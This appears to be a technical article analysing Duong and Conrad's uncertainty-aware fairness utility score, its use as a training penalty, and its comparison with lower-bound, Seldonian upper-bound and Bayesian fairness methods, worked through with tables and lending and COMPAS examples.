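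The second experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. Duong and Conrad trained four kinds of model on 80% of its 7,214 records to predict who would be rearrested within two years, and tested them on the other 20%, about 1,440 people. They counted a prediction of no rearrest as favourable, kept all the racial categories in the data, and defined disparity as the highest group rate of favourable predictions minus the lowest. For every model, Asian defendants had the highest rate and Native American defendants the lowest.

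| Model | Asian | Native American | Disparity | Uncertainty score | Utility | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0 | 72.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.833 | 0.366 | −0.508 | 66.8% |
| Support vector machine | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1.000 | 0.288 | −0.753 | 71.1% |
| Random forest | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1.000 | 0.288 | −0.753 | 70.2% |

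Duong and Conrad conclude that logistic regression, which has the highest utility and accuracy, is the most suitable of the four. But the fairness comparison depends on ten people. One more favourable prediction for a Native American defendant would have made logistic regression's utility 0.38, and one fewer would have made it −0.38.

Observed rates vary most in small groups, so a search for the highest and lowest rates tends to select small groups, as it did here. The uncertainty score does not correct for this search and is calculated as if the two groups had been chosen before anyone saw the results.

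The experiment also gives little evidence that the uncertainty score improves a choice between models. As Duong and Conrad acknowledge, ranking the four models by disparity alone gives the same order as ranking them by utility. No two models had equal disparities and different uncertainty scores, the case in which the utility score should be most useful. Since the logistic regression had a disparity of exactly 0.5, its utility would have been 0 even if the groups had contained thousands of people.

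### What the four preferences leave open

The four preferences settle the order of the corners of the square and nothing else. Duong and Conrad say plainly that other utility functions would satisfy them too, and they advise users to check that a function's rankings match their own preferences. How much could the choice matter? Suppose one classifier approves 600 of 1,000 people in one group and 400 of 1,000 in the other, and a second classifier approves 5 of 10 in both. Each function in this table puts the four corners in the required order:

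| Utility function | 600 of 1,000 and 400 of 1,000 | 5 of 10 and 5 of 10 | Higher utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duong and Conrad's formula | 0.600 | 0.712 | Small groups |
| The same formula with √s in place of s | 0.592 | 0.572 | Large groups |
| Distance from worst, divided by the sum of both distances | 0.800 | 0.754 | Large groups |

The function in the last row is the usual TOPSIS ratio. So two modest changes to the formula, both consistent with every preference Duong and Conrad state, reverse the choice between these classifiers.

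**Variance or standard deviation.** Taking the square root of s puts uncertainty on the same kind of scale as a disparity, since √s is proportional to the standard deviation of the difference between the rates. The lender's uncertainty score of 0.062 would become 0.249, and its equivalent disparity would rise from 0.203 to 0.241. A variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of people, while a standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of that number. With the variance, uncertainty therefore has almost no effect on the ranking once each group has a hundred or so members, even though sampling error can still be as large as the disparities people usually want to detect. Duong and Conrad do not explain why they prefer the variance.

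At the turning point, a disparity of 0.5, all decision-makers get the same utility score, whatever their uncertainty. Duong and Conrad consider this disparity quite high in practice, and they advise against choosing such a decision-maker if its uncertainty is close to zero. Their advice adds a preference that the formula doesn't include.

The paper concludes that discrimination seen in a small sample is preferable to discrimination seen in a large one, but the formula produces that ranking only when the disparity exceeds 0.5. If one company hires 7 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, and another hires 700 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, both have a disparity of 0.4. The small company has a utility of 0.17 and the large one 0.20, so the company with stronger evidence against it scores higher. Most disparities in studies of lending or income prediction are smaller than 0.4, and for all of them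 greater uncertainty lowers the utility.

The four preferences do not require a turning point at 0.5. The function

(0.1 − δ) × (1 − s/2)

also satisfies all four, and its turning point is 0.1. Under this function, uncertainty would raise the utility of a decision-maker with a disparity of 0.2, whereas under Duong and Conrad's it lowers it. Somebody has to decide how large a disparity must be before it counts as unfair, and the choice of utility function makes that decision even if nobody discusses it.

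### The suggestion about training

Duong and Conrad tested only finished decision-makers. They mention training in just one sentence, at the end of their conclusion, where they write that "the utility function can also be incorporated into the loss function". The purpose would be to penalize a model during training for unfairness that is certain. They give no formula for the combined loss and report no experiment that trained a model this way.

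Duong's thesis, which reprints the paper, doesn't develop the idea either. His own methods for reducing bias mostly add or remove training records, and he plans future work on better algorithms for doing so, as well as on further metrics, datasets and regression tasks. Choosing among finished models requires only that the score rank them sensibly. Gradient descent also needs the score to have a useful slope at every point that training passes through, and the four preferences don't constrain that slope.

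## What does that utility score do when it becomes a training penalty?

Duong and Conrad's one sentence about training leaves the details open. The utility score u is high for good decision-makers, whereas training looks for the lowest loss, so a developer who follows the suggestion has to turn the score upside down. The simplest way is to rescale u to run from 0 to 1 and subtract the result from 1:

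penalty = 1 − (u + 1)/2 = ½ × [1 + √(δ² + s²) − √((1 − δ)² + s²)]

Here δ is the disparity and s is the uncertainty score. This utility penalty is 0 for certain fairness, 0.293 for uncertain fairness, 0.707 for uncertain unfairness and 1 for certain unfairness. It equals the equivalent disparity, which was 0.203 for the lender.

Nobody appears to have published a model trained this way. Duong's 2025 papers, as listed in Heinrich Heine Universität's *Publikationen*, are about fair rankings and a sampling method for fair classification. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which proposes a different uncertainty-aware penalty, calls existing training methods "certainty-blind" and does not cite Duong and Conrad's paper. The results below are therefore derived from the published formula. Duong and Conrad don't give them, and no experiment has tested them.

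### Building the penalty

Each training step goes from scores to soft counts, from soft counts to rates and posterior variances, and from those to δ, s and the penalty. For two groups, A and B, and statistical parity:

```
p = model(applicants)                      # scores from 0 to 1
d = sigmoid(κ × (p − τ))                   # smoothed decisions

for each group i in (A, B):
    n[i] = number of applicants in group i
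    k[i] = sum of d over group i           # soft count of approvals
    r[i] = k[i] / n[i]                     # approval rate
    V[i] = (k[i] + 1) × (n[i] − k[i] + 1)
           / ((n[i] + 2)² × (n[i] + 3))    # posterior variance

δ = |r[A] − r[B]|
s = 9 × (V[A] + V[B])
u = sqrt((1 − δ)² + s²) − sqrt(δ² + s²)
penalty = 1 − (u + 1)/2
loss = log_loss(p, outcomes) + λ × penalty
```

The program then computes the gradient of the loss and adjusts the parameters. For equal opportunity, n and k would count only applicants who repaid. In either case, n should be the group's size in the whole training set. If the program counted people within a small batch, s would mostly reflect the batch size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* computes its group counts over the full training set once per pass through the data, because statistics from small batches are too unstable.

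The formula for V works with fractional counts, but the result is then no longer the posterior for any observable data. The only visible oddity is in groups of one, where a smoothed decision of 0.5 gives a variance above 1/18, so s can slightly exceed 1.

The choice of soft count matters more. Many penalties skip the smoothing and average the scores. One of the comparison methods in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), for example, penalises the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities, with no threshold. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that such averages can be almost completely wrong as a measure of the decisions. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0.51 and everyone in group B has a score of 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier approves all of A and none of B, a disparity of 1, but the average scores differ by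 only 0.02. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.6, the classifier would approve everybody, a disparity of 0, but the averages would differ by 0.3.

For the utility penalty, this error affects the uncertainty as well as the disparity. If everyone in two groups of 100 people has a score of 0.51, the classifier approves them all and the true uncertainty score is 0.002. Using average scores instead would give approval rates of 51% and an uncertainty score of 0.044.

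Smoothed decisions are better, but they can also misjudge the disparity when scores are close to the threshold. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that the error in the disparity is at most about 4L × ln 2/κ, where L is the highest density of scores near the threshold. The paper's method uses the equivalent of κ = 20, which gives a worst-case bound of 0.14 when scores are evenly spread (L = 1). When scores crowd around the threshold, L is large and the bound is too loose to be useful. For the scores of 0.51 and 0.49, smoothed decisions with κ = 20 give a disparity of 0.10 when the real one is 1.

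### How uncertainty changes the size of the penalty

If both rates are known exactly, s is 0 and the penalty is

½ × [1 + δ − (1 − δ)] = δ

which is the plain penalty. A developer with very large groups would get the same training run from either design.

Now let s be small compared with both δ and 1 − δ. Each square root has the form √(a² + s²), which is approximately a + s²/(2a). Substituting this into the penalty gives

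penalty ≈ δ + s² × (1 − 2δ) / [4δ(1 − δ)]

The effect of uncertainty depends on the square of s. Since s is roughly proportional to 1/n, the effect shrinks roughly with 1/n². At approval rates of 60% and 40%, uncertainty adds 0.062 to the penalty for two groups of 10, 0.0016 for groups of 100, and 0.00002 for groups of 1,000. As in the ranking, the effect becomes too small to see long before the groups are large enough for uncertainty to be unimportant.

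The approximation fails when the disparity is close to zero. At δ = 0 the penalty is about s/2, so uncertainty has a first-order effect there. For two groups of 100 with approval rates centred on 50%, these are the amounts that uncertainty adds:

| Disparity | Utility penalty | Added by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.002 |

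The addition is largest for a classifier that already treats the groups equally.

The direction of the effect depends on the disparity. Differentiating the penalty with respect to s gives

∂penalty/∂s = (s/2) × [1/√(δ² + s²) − 1/√((1 − δ)² + s²)]

The first fraction is the larger one only when δ is below 0.5, so the crossover in the ranking of finished decision-makers carries over to training: more uncertainty raises the penalty below 0.5 and lowers it above. Two pairs of approval rates, one on each side of it, show the change of direction:

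| Approval rates | Disparity | Penalty, groups of 100 | Penalty, groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.262 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.773 |

Duong and Conrad wanted the loss to penalise decisions that are "certainly unfair". The penalty does this in the second row, where the larger groups provide stronger evidence of unfairness and have the higher penalty. In the first row, the larger groups have the lower penalty. The first row is the normal case in training, because most measured disparities in lending and income prediction are well below 0.5. For most trained models, then, the utility penalty at a given disparity is higher when the unfairness is in doubt.

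### Gradient descent follows the slope

The size of a penalty is not the whole story, because gradient descent responds to slopes. A plain penalty has a slope of 1 with respect to the disparity. The utility penalty has a slope of

∂penalty/∂δ = ½ × [δ/√(δ² + s²) + (1 − δ)/√((1 − δ)² + s²)]

which is always below 1 when there is any uncertainty. At approval rates of 60% and 40%, it is 0.99 for groups of 100 and 0.72 for groups of 10. So although the smaller groups have the higher penalty, training pushes less hard to close their gap. This partly rescues the suggestion. With two groups, the utility penalty acts much like a plain penalty with a reduced weight λ, and the reduction is greater for uncertain disparities.

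But the reduction is poorly matched to sampling noise. If a classifier approves 55 of 100 people in one group and 45 of 100 in the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.24. The groups may well be receiving equal treatment, yet the slope is still 0.96. With the same group sizes, the slope is 0.71 even at a disparity of 0.02, which is less than a third of its standard error.

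With more than two groups, the size of the penalty can matter again. A developer might compute the penalty for every pair of groups and train against the largest. Suppose one pair has 6 approvals out of 10 and 4 out of 10, and another has 62 out of 100 and 38 out of 100. (These pairs don't share a group.)

| Pair | Disparity | 95% interval | Utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 0.20 | −0.23 to 0.63 | 0.262 |
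| 62 of 100 and 38 of 100 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.37 | 0.241 |

Training would start with the first pair, whose gap may be pure chance, and ignore the second, even though its gap is larger and almost certainly real. A plain penalty would apply to the second pair instead. Adding up the penalties of all pairs would avoid this problem, since each pair would then contribute according to its slope.

### What training can change

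A person who wants to reduce uncertainty can collect more data. Gradient descent cannot. Under statistical parity, n is the number of applicants in a group, and under equal opportunity it is the number who would repay. The training data fix both. The only way for training to change s is through the approval rates r, and for one group the slope is

∂s/∂r = 9n² × (1 − 2r) / [(n + 2)² × (n + 3)]

which is roughly 9(1 − 2r)/n in a large group. Rates near 0 or 1 have the lowest uncertainty scores, which is why decision-makers who approved everybody or nobody topped Duong and Conrad's synthetic ranking. Below a disparity of 0.5, training therefore has a reason to approve nearly everyone or nearly no one.

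The effect is easiest to see when the groups have equal approval rates. A plain penalty would then be zero, whatever the rate.

| Approval rate in both groups | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.144 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

With groups of 10 and λ = 1, approving everyone instead of half the applicants in each group would lower the total training loss as long as it added less than 0.094 to the log loss. With groups of 1,000, that limit falls to 0.002, which is unlikely to change a model noticeably. The incentive to approve everyone is a problem for small groups and for large penalty weights.

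In small groups, the utility penalty can be lower for an unequal classifier than for an equal one. Approving 5 of 10 people in each group has a penalty of 0.144. Approving all 10 in one group and 9 of 10 in the other has a penalty of only 0.134, despite a disparity of 0.10, as does approving nobody in one group and one person in the other. Berk and colleagues warned about a general drift towards one prediction for everyone. The utility penalty also affects which prediction that is, depending on the starting approval rates. A lender that approves most applicants would drift towards approving all of them, while one that approves a small minority would drift towards approving nobody.

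This problem has two limits. If only one group's rate changes, narrowing the gap always lowers the utility penalty, because the direct effect of the smaller disparity outweighs any effect through s. When the disparity is above 0.5, the incentive to raise uncertainty is helpful, because one group's rate must be above one half and the other's below it, so moving either rate towards one half both raises the uncertainty and narrows the gap.

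Soft counts also let training lower the penalty without changing any decisions. Suppose the classifier approves everyone in two groups of 100, all with scores of 0.55. With κ = 10, the smoothed approval rate is 62% and s is 0.041. If training raises all the scores to 0.75, the smoothed rate rises to 92% and s falls to 0.013, which lowers the penalty even though everyone was already approved.

### When the model chooses who counts

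Predictive parity compares repayment rates among approved applicants. In the pseudocode, n becomes the sum of a group's smoothed decisions, and k becomes the same sum over only the applicants who repaid. The model now affects how many people are in the calculation as well as their repayment rate.

Below the crossover, this can be benign. The lender's classifier meets predictive parity, with 54 of 60 approved applicants repaying in group A and 18 of 20 in group B, and its utility penalty is 0.029. If the lender approved ten more people from group B and nine of them repaid, the disparity would still be zero, but the penalty would fall to 0.022. The penalty would thus push training slightly toward approving more applicants from the smaller group, provided they are as likely to repay as those already approved.

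Above the crossover, the incentive reverses. Suppose 90 of 100 approved applicants repay in one group and 6 of 20 in the other, a disparity of 0.60. If the model halves its approvals in the second group, and 3 of 10 repay, the penalty falls from 0.598 to 0.595. The reduction is tiny, but it rewards the model for giving fewer loans to the group with less data. If the model approves nobody in a group, the repayment rate is 0/0, so the program needs a rule for that case.

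Duong and Conrad warn of a similar problem with human decision-makers. Someone who knows the method could deliberately increase the uncertainty by generally rejecting candidates from a very small group. This does not work with their formula under statistical parity. Rejecting all ten members of a group instead of approving four lowers the group's scaled variance from 0.34 to 0.11, since the rejected candidates still count towards n. The strategy works only if rejection also removes people from the count, as it does under predictive parity.

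Their remedy is to merge minority groups into one large group. This makes the uncertainty harder to manipulate, but it can hide discrimination against one of the merged groups. In his thesis, Duong himself objects to earlier bias-reduction methods that merge groups, because they ignore the discrimination that the smallest groups face.

### Possible repairs

Duong and Conrad allow other utility functions, so a developer can change the formula before using it in training. Three changes address the problems above, but there are no published tests of them with this penalty.

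**Moving the crossover.** The earlier utility function with a turning point at 0.1 generalises to (c − δ) × (1 − s/2), where c can be any disparity between 0 and 1. Rescaling it gives the penalty

δ + (c − δ) × s/2

With no uncertainty, this is still δ. With c = 0.1, uncertainty lowers the penalty for every disparity above 0.1, including many of the gaps that developers want to reduce.

**Using the standard error.** Replacing s with √s makes the effect of uncertainty fade more slowly as groups grow. For disparities well away from 0 and 1, it then shrinks roughly with 1/n instead of 1/n². This table compares the possible penalties at approval rates of 60% and 40%:

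| Penalty | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Utility penalty | 0.262 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| Utility penalty with √s | 0.313 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| Crossover at 0.1 | 0.183 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Crossover at 0.1, with √s | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.197 |

The standard error alone strengthens both an effect that was already in the wrong direction and the incentive towards uniform decisions. For two groups of 100 with equal rates, approving everyone instead of half would lower the penalty by 0.074, compared with 0.021 under the original formula. Only the formulas in the last two rows penalise the more certain disparity more heavily, and only the last still makes a visible difference at 1,000 people per group.

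Moving the crossover has a drawback under predictive parity. Suppose 90 of 100 approved applicants repay in one group and 14 of 20 in the other. If the model halves its approvals in the second group and 7 of 10 repay, the disparity stays at 0.20. The original utility penalty rises from 0.208 to 0.221, but with the crossover at 0.1 and s in the formula, the penalty falls from 0.195 to 0.192. Because the revised penalty is lighter when unfairness is uncertain, training can lower it at an ordinary level of disparity by making that disparity less certain.

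A programmer can hold s fixed in the gradient with a stop-gradient, an operation that makes the training software treat a quantity as a constant when it computes the gradient. In the pseudocode, this takes one extra line, `s = stop_gradient(s)`, before the calculation of u. The program still recomputes s at every step, but the gradient no longer contains any information about how to change it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses a stop-gradient in its own penalty to keep training from raising a noise threshold instead of shrinking the disparity. The average threshold did not drift upwards in the paper's check of its training runs.

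For the utility penalty, a stop-gradient would remove the direct incentive towards uniform decisions, and with it the incentive to change how many people count under predictive parity merely to alter s. It would also make the position of the crossover irrelevant to the direction of each step, because the sign of ∂penalty/∂s would no longer enter the calculation. All that remains is the slope with respect to δ, which is always positive. The penalty then works as a plain penalty whose weight depends on the uncertainty. At rates of 60% and 40%, these are the multipliers on λ:

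| Quantity held fixed | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| √s | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The combination in the second row comes closer than the published formula to what Duong and Conrad suggested. It pushes harder against well-established disparities, needs no choice of c, and offers no direct reward for changing the uncertainty. However, the steps no longer follow the full gradient of the loss that the program reports, so that loss can rise because s has changed, even while the disparity is falling. This could mislead a developer who uses the loss to decide when to stop training.

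The other drawback is that the discount is modest even when a gap could easily be chance. For approval rates of 55% and 45% in groups of 100, holding √s fixed gives a multiplier of 0.70, so training would still push against the gap with 70% of the force of a plain penalty. A developer who wants no push against such gaps needs a penalty built on a confidence interval.

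## Should doubtful unfairness be penalised less, or more?

Suppose a classifier approves 6 of 10 applicants in group A and 4 of 10 in group B. The disparity is 0.20, but its 95% interval runs from −0.229 to 0.629, so the classifier might favour A heavily, treat the groups alike or favour B. With 100 people in each group and the same approval rates, the interval runs from 0.064 to 0.336, which leaves little doubt that the classifier favours A. Some methods reduce the penalty when the evidence of unfairness is weak, and others increase it.

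### Three policies

A lower-bound penalty counts only the part of a disparity that sampling noise cannot explain:

lower-bound penalty = max(0, δ − 1.96 × SE)

where δ is the measured disparity and SE is its standard error. An upper-bound penalty counts the largest disparity that the data still allow:

upper-bound penalty = δ + 1.96 × SE

The third policy averages the disparity over the posterior distribution, so that every possible pair of true rates counts in proportion to its probability:

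posterior-average penalty = E[ |θA − θB| given the data ]

Here θA and θB are the true approval rates. With a flat prior on each rate, the penalties at 60% and 40% are:

| Penalty | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0 | 0.064 | 0.157 |
| Plain penalty | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Posterior average | 0.210 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| Utility penalty | 0.262 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
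| Upper bound | 0.629 | 0.336 | 0.243 |

At this disparity, the utility penalty behaves like a weaker version of the upper bound. The posterior average barely changes because the prior narrows the gap about as much as taking the absolute value widens it on average. When the measured rates are equal, only taking the absolute value has an effect. If a classifier approves 5 of 10 people in each group, the posterior average is 0.158, although the measured disparity is zero.

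As with the utility penalty, a larger value does not mean a stronger effect on training. If the two rates move towards each other at the same speed, the slope of the upper-bound penalty is 0.91 for groups of 10 and 0.97 for groups of 100, close to the plain penalty's 1, because the margin of 1.96 × SE depends mostly on group size. The upper bound therefore matters most when a developer compares it with a limit. With a limit of 0.30, training would continue to narrow the gap for the groups of 10 and 100, but would not have to for the groups of 1,000.

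The lower-bound penalty has a slope of 0 for the groups of 10 and about 1 for the groups of 100. The posterior average's slope with respect to the estimated difference is roughly the probability that A is ahead minus the probability that B is, because widening the gap in A's favour increases unfairness if A is truly ahead and reduces it if B is. This slope is about 0.6 (0.80 − 0.20) for the groups of 10 and almost 1 for the groups of 100.

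### Lower bound: an uncertainty-aware tree

Gottard, Verrina and Giordano (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees*, use a lower bound to build a classification tree, which sorts people with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether income exceeds a certain amount. The standard algorithm, CART, adds one question at a time, choosing the available question with the highest information gain, meaning the largest reduction in impurity. The impurity of a set of people is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share with a positive outcome.

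For example, if 50 of 100 borrowers repaid, the impurity is 0.50. If a question splits them into two sets of 50, with 40 repayments in one and 10 in the other, each set has an impurity of 0.32, so the gain is 0.18. CART only compares such numbers and needs no gradient, so it can use real yes/no counts instead of soft counts.

For each question, Gottard and her co-authors also calculate the interval for the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. They then adjust the gain:

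- If the interval includes zero, the gain stays the same.
- If the interval excludes zero, the adjusted gain is λ × (1 − φ) × gain.

φ is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, which is the lower-bound penalty. Their λ lies between 0 and 1 and works in the opposite direction to an ordinary penalty weight, because a smaller λ means a heavier penalty.

The formula's output jumps at the point where the interval starts to exclude zero. Suppose there are two groups of 100 and λ = 0.5. If the approval rates are 56% and 44%, the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.258, and the question keeps its full gain. If two of the 200 decisions change, so that the rates are 57% and 43%, the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.277, and the question loses half its gain. The jump disappears only at λ = 1.

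The published experiments use values of λ from 0.005 to 0.5. At 0.005, a question loses 99.5% of its gain as soon as the interval excludes zero, and a much larger φ can remove only the remaining 0.5%. The method then works almost like a significance test, and the size of the proven disparity hardly matters. A factor of 1 − wφ, where w is the weight, would penalise the same questions without the sudden drop in gain, though the paper doesn't test this.

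The interval is also calculated only from the people who have reached that point in the tree. As the tree branches, fewer people reach each point, so the intervals get wider. A question that is penalised near the top may therefore not be penalised further down.

Gottard and her co-authors compared their tree with ordinary CART on one synthetic and four real datasets, using 30% of each for testing.

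| Dataset (protected attribute) | λ | Disparity, CART | Disparity, fair tree | Accuracy, CART | Accuracy, fair tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.135 | 70.7% | 67.2% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.005 | 0.240 | 0.061 | 69.1% | 60.6% |
| COMPAS (gender) | 0.01 | 0.172 | 0.062 | 69.1% | 65.6% |
| Adult (gender) | 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| German credit (age) | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.012 | 69.7% | 72.3% |
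| Portuguese students (gender) | 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 92.3% | 91.2% |

The disparity fell in every test. The paper describes the impact on accuracy as minimal, but accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points for COMPAS with race. The gain on German credit is about eight people in a test set of 300. For the students, both trees' intervals include zero, so there was no established disparity to remove.

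The experiments leave out the most important comparison, a tree with the same penalty on the measured disparity but no interval. The results therefore show that penalising unfair splits can reduce disparity, but not that accounting for uncertainty helps.

### Upper bound: Seldonian algorithms

An upper-bound policy treats a model as unfair until the data show otherwise. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, designed a family of algorithms on this principle and named them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a limit ε on the disparity and an acceptable probability of failure α. The algorithm must then satisfy

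P(it returns a model whose true disparity exceeds ε) ≤ α

The probability describes the algorithm over all the datasets it might receive. A particular finished model either exceeds the limit or doesn't.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find the most accurate model that seems likely to pass a safety test. This is candidate selection.
3. Use the second part for the safety test. If the upper bound on the candidate's disparity is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

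The test needs separate data because a search through many models tends to find one that looks fair on the search data by luck. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in deciding how far an AI agent may depart from a safe way of acting, where choosing the largest departure that still looks safe favours departures whose risk has been underestimated.

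Thomas and his co-authors explain why they don't rely on a plain penalty. In one simulation, they predicted job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés, using training sets of 1,000 people. Ordinary regression gave one group an average advantage of 0.67 in prediction error, on a scale where most aptitudes fell between −3 and 3. A penalty weight of about 4.9 reduced the average to 0.1, but finding that weight took many simulated datasets that a real user would not have. Halving the weight left a much larger disparity, and doubling it made the predictions unnecessarily inaccurate. With a small sample, even a very large weight gives no guarantee, because a disparity can be zero in the sample but large in the population.

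The team that developed Seldonian algorithms tested them on the records of 43,303 university students, predicting grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian algorithms kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% confidence.

This protection can require a lot of data. Suppose the lender sets a limit of 0.10 and tests a classifier on 100 people from group A and 50 from group B. Even if the classifier approved exactly half of each group, the upper bound on the gap in approval rates would be 0.17, so the classifier would fail. With the same approval rates and groups of equal size, it would need 193 people per group to pass.

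That figure relies on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution, would require 738 people per group. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses an approximate bound quasi-Seldonian, because its guarantee is also approximate.

A result of "No Solution Found" leaves the lender with its existing process. Thomas and his co-authors consider their approach most suitable where such a fallback exists. But the fallback has not passed the safety test either, and the lender may have wanted to replace it because it was unfair. An upper-bound rule on new models protects people only if the old process is acceptable.

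*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) deals with the fallback more directly. Its algorithm, ELF, can require that a new lending model leave a disadvantaged group at least as well off as the old one did, for example in its savings rate two years later. ELF estimates the new model's effect from past outcomes, giving more weight to those that followed decisions the new model would be more likely to make. Weber and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, if a fair solution exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the data grow. The guarantee assumes that the world has not changed since the data were collected, which is a lot to assume when each outcome takes two years to observe.

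*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to representations, which are condensed descriptions of each person that other developers can use to train their own models. The aim is to limit the disparity of every model that anyone might build on a representation.

To estimate the worst case, Luo and his co-authors train an adversary, a model that tries to work out each person's group from the representation. Decisions that separate the groups as well as possible also have the largest possible disparity. Their method, FRG, then adds to the training loss the term

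λ × (upper bound on the adversary's disparity − ε)

and adjusts λ during training. This puts an upper bound directly into the loss as a weighted penalty. Because training uses the same data repeatedly, they inflate the bound at this stage. The final test uses the 10% of the training records that they had set aside. If the candidate fails, the algorithm stops, since testing one candidate after another would eventually let an unfair one through by chance.

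When trained on 20 random samples from each of three datasets, FRG stayed within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, as intended, and also returned a usable solution at least 90% of the time. Each of six competing methods either broke the limit too often or predicted less accurately. However, twenty runs are few for checking such a guarantee, because 18 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, which training can only approximate.

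### Upper bounds for unreliable group labels

More data does not help if the uncertainty comes from wrong group labels. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) calculates how unfair a model can be when it looks perfectly fair on the recorded labels. If the recorded groups have the right sizes but a share γ of each true group is mislabelled, a group's true approval rate can differ from the overall rate by as much as γ.

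In the worst case, errors in recorded group membership can hide a large disparity. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 members, and the records put 20 members of each in the wrong group. The classifier approves 50 of the 100 people recorded as A, all of whom truly belong to A. It also approves 50 of those recorded as B, including all 20 who truly belong to A. The measured disparity is zero, but the classifier has approved 70 members of A and 30 of B, a true disparity of 0.40.

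Wang and her co-authors developed two remedies, both of which train against the worst case that the available information allows:

- The first needs only a limit on the share of wrong labels. It requires the model to be fair for every set of groups within that distance of the recorded ones.
- The second also needs a smaller dataset with both true and recorded labels. From this it estimates how often members of each group appear under each label, then considers the worst way of assigning people that fits those frequencies.

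They tested both remedies on the Adult dataset and on data from 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, after deliberately changing between 10% and 50% of the group labels. A model that relied on the altered labels became less fair to the true groups as more labels were changed. Both remedies met the fairness criteria on average at every noise level, but they led to more prediction errors.

With correct labels, enforcing fairness on Adult raised the error rate only from 14.47% to 14.59%. Much of the error added by the remedies therefore comes from not knowing who belongs to which group. The first remedy generally made more errors than the second because it guards against situations that the extra data would rule out. *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (2024) applies a similar worst-case approach to sorting people into clusters, and in its simplest form the method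 needs only a maximum number of wrong labels.

### Posterior average: Bayesian fairness

Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Fairness*, average over possible worlds instead of preparing for the worst one. Each world, θ, is a complete statistical description of how people's characteristics, groups and outcomes are related. Data make some worlds more probable than others, and training looks for the decision rule that maximises

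average over θ of [ (1 − λ) × utility in θ − λ × unfairness in θ ]

Utility could be the share of correct decisions. The fairness criterion is balance, which requires that people with the same true outcome receive each decision at the same rate in every group. Balance extends the equal opportunity criterion to people who don't qualify.

The measured disparity can depend on whether a developer averages over possible worlds before or after measuring it. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and a decision rule favours group A by 0.20 in one and group B by 0.20 in the other. A developer who averages the worlds and then measures the disparity will find none. Measuring the disparity in each world and then averaging gives 0.20, which is the true size of the disparity whichever world is real.

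Dimitrakakis and his co-authors average unfairness across possible worlds because requiring perfect fairness in every one can be too strict. They prove that sometimes the only rule that meets this requirement ignores everything about the applicant, even when each world has its own useful fair rule. They also observe that greater uncertainty tends to make the best rule more random. Random decisions can satisfy balance, but a rejected applicant may not consider them fair.

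They compared their Bayesian rule with the simpler method that averages the worlds first. In simulations with eight possible worlds, both achieved the same utility, but the Bayesian rule was less unfair. This difference disappeared as data accumulated, as their theory predicts. On COMPAS, with 6,000 records for training and 1,214 for testing, the two methods performed equally well when fairness had no weight, and the Bayesian rule did better when fairness had some weight.

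The Bayesian rule had a larger advantage when its decisions determined which outcomes it could observe. In that experiment, data on whether a defendant reoffended were available only if the program decided to release that person. The Bayesian rule did better there even when fairness had no weight. The experiments don't compare it with a lower-bound or upper-bound rule, so they support taking uncertainty into account but don't show which of the three rules is best.

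### The case for waiting and the case for acting

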